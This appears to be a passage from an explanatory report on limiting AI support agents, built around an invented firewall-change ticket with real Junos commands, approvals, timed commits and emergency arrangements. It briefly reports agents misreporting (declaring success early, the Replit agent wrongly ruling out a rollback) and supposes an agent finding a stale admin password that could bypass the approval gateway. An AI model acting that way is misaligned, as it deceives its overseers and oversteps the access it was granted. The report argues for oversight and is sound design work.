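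This separates what the agent did from what it has checked and what it doesn't know. It also avoids wrongly ruling out a rollback, as the Replit agent did. An account of the agent's motives would add little, like the confessions described earlier.

Waiting for a person to repair the agent's damage prolongs an outage, and the STRATUS results suggest that quick undoing can help a great deal. But an agent that has just misread a system is likely to misread it again, and a failed recovery can destroy the last good copy. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent reverse its own change when the customer has approved that undo in advance, someone has tested it, and software confirms that nobody has changed the target since. A person should handle every other repair, such as restoring a whole database over newer records or recovering files from a damaged disk.

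Even when a system appears to have recovered, someone should check it again later. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of 20 realistic repair tasks, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded 65% of the time. Common failures included repairs that didn't last and agents that declared success too early. The provider should therefore keep the saved state for days after the ticket closes.

The agent's own records may also need correcting. If the agent filed its mistaken repair as a solved case, someone has to remove that entry, or another copy of the agent may find it and apply the same repair to the next customer. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works and found that researchers have concentrated on how agents store and retrieve information, and much less on how to reverse the effects of that information.

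## How would these limits work on a single firewall request?

The ticket in this section is invented, including its people, companies and figures, but the firewall commands are real ones from Junos, Juniper's operating system.

Calder Foods pays a managed-service provider to look after its network, and the provider's support agent can edit Calder's firewall. At 10:12 on Tuesday 8 December, an email arrives from an address at Calder's domain, signed Dana Whitlock:

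> Open the firewall so our contractor can reach the finance server, it's urgent.

### Looking without changing anything

A firewall compares each new connection with a list of rules. A typical rule specifies a source address (where the connection comes from), a destination address, and a port (the number that identifies a service on the destination machine).

The agent starts with a read-only account, which NIST's 2009 *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* recommends for inspecting logs. The agent finds the finance server, FIN-01, in Calder's inventory. The server has its own public address, 198.51.100.20, and monitoring shows that it is running normally. Only two rules cover traffic from the internet to this server. One admits Calder's bank, and the other, "deny-rest", blocks and logs everything else.

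So nothing is broken, and Dana is asking to change a deliberate restriction. NIST calls this arrangement "deny by default" and gives an accounting database behind an inner firewall as an example of a system worth protecting even from a company's own staff.

Junos has a command that shows which rule would apply to a given connection. The command needs the source and destination addresses, both port numbers and the protocol, according to Juniper Networks' *Monitoring and Troubleshooting Security Policies*. The agent knows only the destination, so it can't run the test yet. The log shows that eleven outside addresses tried to reach FIN-01 this morning. One may be the contractor's, but the others could be automated scans, and the agent shouldn't guess which is which. If Calder didn't log blocked connections, turning on logging would also be a change, and it would slow the firewall slightly.

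The agent should read the rules from the firewall itself, not from a copy. Cisco's AI assistant for its firewalls receives configuration changes only every 24 hours, so it could miss a rule added earlier that day.

### What the request leaves out

Dana hasn't given the source address, the port or the duration. She probably doesn't know the port, but the agent can work it out from the job the contractor has to do. It replies:

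> Which company is the contractor, and what do they need to do on the finance server? What address will they connect from (their IT staff can tell you), and on what date will they finish?

Dana answers that Linden Systems, which maintains the finance software, has to correct a report through the software's web page. Linden will connect from 203.0.113.45 and finish on Friday. The web page uses port 443, the usual one for encrypted web traffic.

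The source address needs the most care because it determines who can connect, and an impostor would supply their own address. The agent looks up Linden in Calder's supplier register, which lists the same address. If the register had no address for Linden, somebody at Calder would have to phone Linden on the number in the contract.

In Cisco's *Automate policy rule creation*, an assistant asks similar questions when an administrator wants to let one employee use Facebook from the office. It asks whether "Facebook" means an application, a web address or a network zone, collects the other details, and creates the rule only after the administrator confirms a summary. It rejects incomplete requests, but its list of required details doesn't include an end date. This design makes sense for an administrator who is entitled to decide, but if Dana could confirm the summary, she would be approving her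 own request.

### Who is asking, and who may decide

The email doesn't prove who sent it, so the agent asks Dana to sign in to the support portal through Calder's identity system, and she does.

Calder's list of authorized contacts shows that Dana, the office manager, may request network changes but not approve them. The inventory names the financial controller, Marta Lind, as the owner of FIN-01. Under Calder's agreement with the provider, a system's owner authorizes any change to outside access to it, so Marta must decide on this request.

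### Why a rule that is easy to remove still needs approval

Calder has approved a standard change that lets the agent open a port on a test web server for up to a week. That approval excludes finance and personnel systems, so Dana's request is a normal change.

AWS Managed Services, which runs cloud accounts for customers, starts from a more permissive rule. *Security Group*, an entry in its catalogue of changes, lists adding an inbound rule as an automated job that needs AWS's approval but not the customer's. However, *Change request security reviews in AMS Advanced* says that a change goes to the customer's "authorized risk approver" if it departs from AWS's technical standards in a way that might weaken security. Both arrangements allow for the same command being routine on one server and risky on another.

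Marta has to approve the rule before it takes effect, even for a short trial and even though the agent can delete it in seconds. Deleting the rule only stops further access. On a line that carries 100 megabits per second, someone could copy 3.75 GB in five minutes, which might be all of Calder's accounts. In the reversibility classes described earlier, the edit alone would be R1 (restorable), but the possible disclosure makes the change R4 (irreversible).

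### The narrowest rule that would do

Taken literally, "open the firewall" could mean letting any outside address reach every port on the server, with no end date. The agent drafts this instead:

```
set security address-book global address linden-office 203.0.113.45/32
set schedulers scheduler ticket-4821 start-date 2026-12-08.14:00 stop-date 2026-12-11.18:00
edit security policies from-zone internet to-zone finance
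set policy ticket-4821 match source-address linden-office
set policy ticket-4821 match destination-address fin-01
set policy ticket-4821 match application junos-https
set policy ticket-4821 then permit
set policy ticket-4821 then log session-close
set policy ticket-4821 scheduler-name ticket-4821
insert policy ticket-4821 before policy deny-rest
```

The draft allows one outside address to reach one service on one server until Friday at 18:00, and logs each connection when it closes. The last line puts the new rule before "deny-rest" because the firewall applies the first rule that matches. If the new rule came after "deny-rest", it would have no effect.

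Even this rule allows more access than the job requires, because everyone in Linden's office probably shares one public address. Only the finance software's own login would distinguish the consultant from a colleague. NIST describes virtual private networks (VPNs) as one of the most common ways to control access by user. Some providers would refuse to open a finance server directly to the internet and would insist on a VPN account for the consultant. That would be narrower and would also work from the consultant's home, but it takes longer to set up. For a three-day job from a known office, either choice is defensible.

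### Asking the owner

Marta gets an email telling her that a request is waiting in the support portal. The email contains no sign-in link. Microsoft follows the same practice with Customer Lockbox, the product described earlier that asks customers before an engineer sees their data, presumably because criminals send convincing imitations of such emails. In the portal, Marta reads a message that software has generated from the draft rule and the ticket:

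> May I let Linden Systems' office (203.0.113.45) open the web page of the finance server, FIN-01, from 14:00 today until 17:55 on Friday 11 December? Dana Whitlock requested this so that Linden can correct a report. Anyone in that office who has a login for the finance software could use the connection. The address matches your supplier register. I can remove the access within a minute, but that won't undo any reading or copying of data by then. If you don't answer by 17:00 today, I will change nothing and the request will lapse.

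Marta confirms with a colleague that Linden is expected this week and approves the request at 13:40. Her approval covers this exact rule and its removal on Friday.

### Five minutes to show that it works

The agent waits until Linden's consultant is ready to test the connection. At 14:00 it goes through these steps:

1. It opens a private copy of the configuration. Juniper Networks' *Commit the Configuration* explains that up to 32 people can edit a device at once, and that an ordinary commit activates all their pending edits. If the agent used the shared copy, it could put a technician's half-finished work into effect without anyone's approval. A commit from a private copy activates only the agent's own changes.
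2. The gateway compares the draft with the rule that Marta approved and checks that her approval is still in force.
3. The agent enters `commit confirmed 5 comment "ticket 4821, approved by M. Lind"`. The rule takes effect, and the firewall will return to its earlier configuration at 14:05 unless the agent confirms the change. The test should take about two minutes.
4. It tests the rule, as described below.
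5. At 14:03 it sends a second commit, which makes the new configuration permanent. The rule still has its own end date.

NIST recommends testing that a firewall blocks what it should as well as allowing what it should. The agent therefore asks the firewall which rule applies to each of four connections to FIN-01:

| Source | Port | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Linden's office, 203.0.113.45 | 443 | "ticket-4821" allows it |
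| A neighbouring address, 203.0.113.46 | 443 | "deny-rest" blocks it |
| Linden's office | 22 (remote login) | "deny-rest" blocks it |
| Calder's bank | 443 | The bank's existing rule allows it |

These tests only look up the rules, so they can't show whether something else is blocking the traffic. The consultant also opens the web page, and the agent checks that the firewall's count of connections under the new rule has risen from zero.

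The agent must avoid running `commit check` during the five minutes. The command normally just looks for errors in a draft, so a provider might well include it among the agent's read-only commands. But according to Juniper Networks, it also confirms a pending timed commit, so an agent that ran it as a precaution would cancel the automatic undo before finishing its tests.

The gateway can also stop the trial early, for example if Marta changes her mind at 14:02. If the agent works through NETCONF, an interface that lets programs configure network devices, another program can end the agent's session while the change is still unconfirmed. According to Juniper, the firewall then restores the earlier configuration.

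### Making sure the access ends

An end date on a firewall rule may not disconnect someone who is already connected. Juniper Networks' *Scheduling Security Policies* says that a rule becomes inactive when its schedule ends, but its open sessions time out only if the policy-rematch setting is on. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Policy Object*, a schedule on the company's firewalls affects only new sessions. Fortinet firewalls let existing sessions continue unless the administrator has turned on an option that ends them at the stop time.

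The agent shouldn't turn on policy-rematch to solve this, because the setting applies to every rule on the firewall and Marta approved only one. Deleting the rule is a narrower solution, since a Juniper firewall by default closes a deleted rule's active sessions, according to Juniper Networks' *Policy rematch*. The provider's software therefore deletes the rule at 17:55 on Friday, while the rule is still active, and checks that no session remains. If that job fails, the schedule at least stops new connections at 18:00.

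### The record on the ticket

NIST recommends a comment on every rule and a log of all rule changes. The rule's name and the commit comment both contain the ticket number, so an auditor who finds the rule can look up the reason for it. The agent writes on the ticket:

> Dana Whitlock requested access for Linden Systems and signed in through the portal. Marta Lind, owner of FIN-01, approved the attached rule at 13:40. I activated it at 14:00 on a five-minute timer. All four rule checks gave the expected result, Linden reached the web page, and I confirmed the change at 14:03. Access ends on Friday 11 December at 17:55. I have not checked what Linden's staff can see once they log in.

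On Friday the software adds the time of removal, the number of connections and the amount of data that Linden transferred. The firewall's log can't show which records Linden read, but an unexpectedly large transfer would give Marta a reason to check the finance software's log.

### If Dana is not on the list

If Dana signs in successfully but isn't on Calder's list of people who may request network changes, the agent should not draft the rule. It can tell her that someone on the list has to make the request, and offer to pass it on. If a listed contact agrees to take it over, the ticket continues as before and still needs Marta's approval.

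Some providers would send the request straight to Marta, since her approval authorizes the change. This is quicker and seems reasonable for a low-risk system, but a request from the provider looks as if somebody has already vetted it. Reviewers miss many bad requests even without that reassurance, so the extra step is probably worth the delay for a finance server. A provider that does go straight to Marta should begin the message by stating that Dana isn't on the list.

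### If Marta does not answer

The request lapses at 17:00, and the firewall stays as it was. Before then, the agent should try Marta's deputy, if Calder has named one, and tell Dana that nobody has approved the change yet. It shouldn't suggest that she email the finance data to Linden instead, because that would bypass the same decision.

Calder has to appoint the deputy in advance. In the Azure version of Customer Lockbox, Microsoft doesn't recognise approvers appointed after it has begun processing a request. This rule can be inconvenient when the only approver is on holiday, but it prevents someone from becoming an approver just to push a waiting request through.

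Providers could reasonably choose a different deadline. Microsoft lets an unanswered request expire after four days in Azure but after 12 hours in Microsoft 365, where an approved engineer gets at most four hours of access. A long deadline suits approvers who are often away, while a short one makes it less likely that the contractor's address or the reason for the work has changed by the time someone says yes. If Marta replies on Wednesday morning, the agent should send her a fresh request with new dates.

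### If the finance server is down

Now suppose the finance software has failed, Calder can't send invoices, and only Linden can repair it. Each hour of downtime costs Calder $5,000. Monitoring shows the failure, so the agent doesn't have to rely on Dana's word that the matter is urgent.

Delay now does more harm, but the agent has no more authority than before. What it may do depends on what Calder arranged beforehand. Calder might have agreed that during a confirmed outage of FIN-01, Calder's duty manager can allow Linden to connect from the registered address for two hours. In that case, the agent phones the duty manager instead of waiting for Marta, sets the rule to expire after two hours, and tells Marta at once. It keeps the timed commit and the tests because they take only a few minutes and a firewall mistake during an outage could add a second fault.

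Without such an agreement, the agent keeps the rule ready to activate and keeps calling Marta and anyone else Calder has authorized to decide. If it takes two hours to reach someone, Calder loses $10,000, which is a good reason to arrange emergency approval in advance.

Microsoft makes different choices in different products. In Azure, emergencies such as a major outage don't trigger a request to the customer. Microsoft says these cases are rare and that most don't require access to customer data. For Power Platform, its set of tools for building business applications, Microsoft warns that an engineer can't continue investigating until the customer approves, which could prolong an outage.

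The Azure exception covers Microsoft's own engineers, who work under Microsoft's controls and audits, so it is a weaker precedent for letting an outside company into a customer's finance server. The customer should choose the emergency rule, because a retailer that loses sales every minute of an outage might still want a broad one, while a law firm might prefer a longer outage to any unapproved access.

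### If the agent finds an administrator's password

Suppose Marta hasn't answered and the gateway is blocking the change. While reading old tickets about FIN-01, the agent finds a note from 2024 with the password for the firewall's own administrator account. That account connects directly to the firewall, so the agent could use it to add the rule without the gateway.

The agent should not use the administrator's password that was left in a ticket, or even test whether it still works, because nobody gave the agent that password for this job. Using it would also falsify the record, because the firewall would log the change under the administrator's name.

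Marta's approval wouldn't change this, because she would be approving a rule for Linden, not the use of someone else's account. If the gateway were down after she approved the rule, the agent should hand the change to a technician with their own access.

The agent reports the note's location to Calder's security contact, without repeating the password, so that Calder can change the password and remove the note. It doesn't tell Dana, who doesn't need to know. The firewall request is still pending with Marta.

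Providers may disagree about whether the agent should continue with the ticket after reading a working password. Some would end the session immediately, since the agent might repeat the password in a later message. Others would remove the password from the session and let the agent continue. Stopping is safer, but old tickets contain so many passwords that an agent might rarely finish a diagnosis. Continuing seems acceptable if the agent has only read the password, but trying to use it should end the session.

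The provider can also limit where a stray password works. NIST notes that some firewalls can restrict which addresses administrators change the rules from, and recommends doing so where possible. If Calder's firewall had accepted changes only from the gateway and one technician's workstation, the agent could not have used the password from its own machine.
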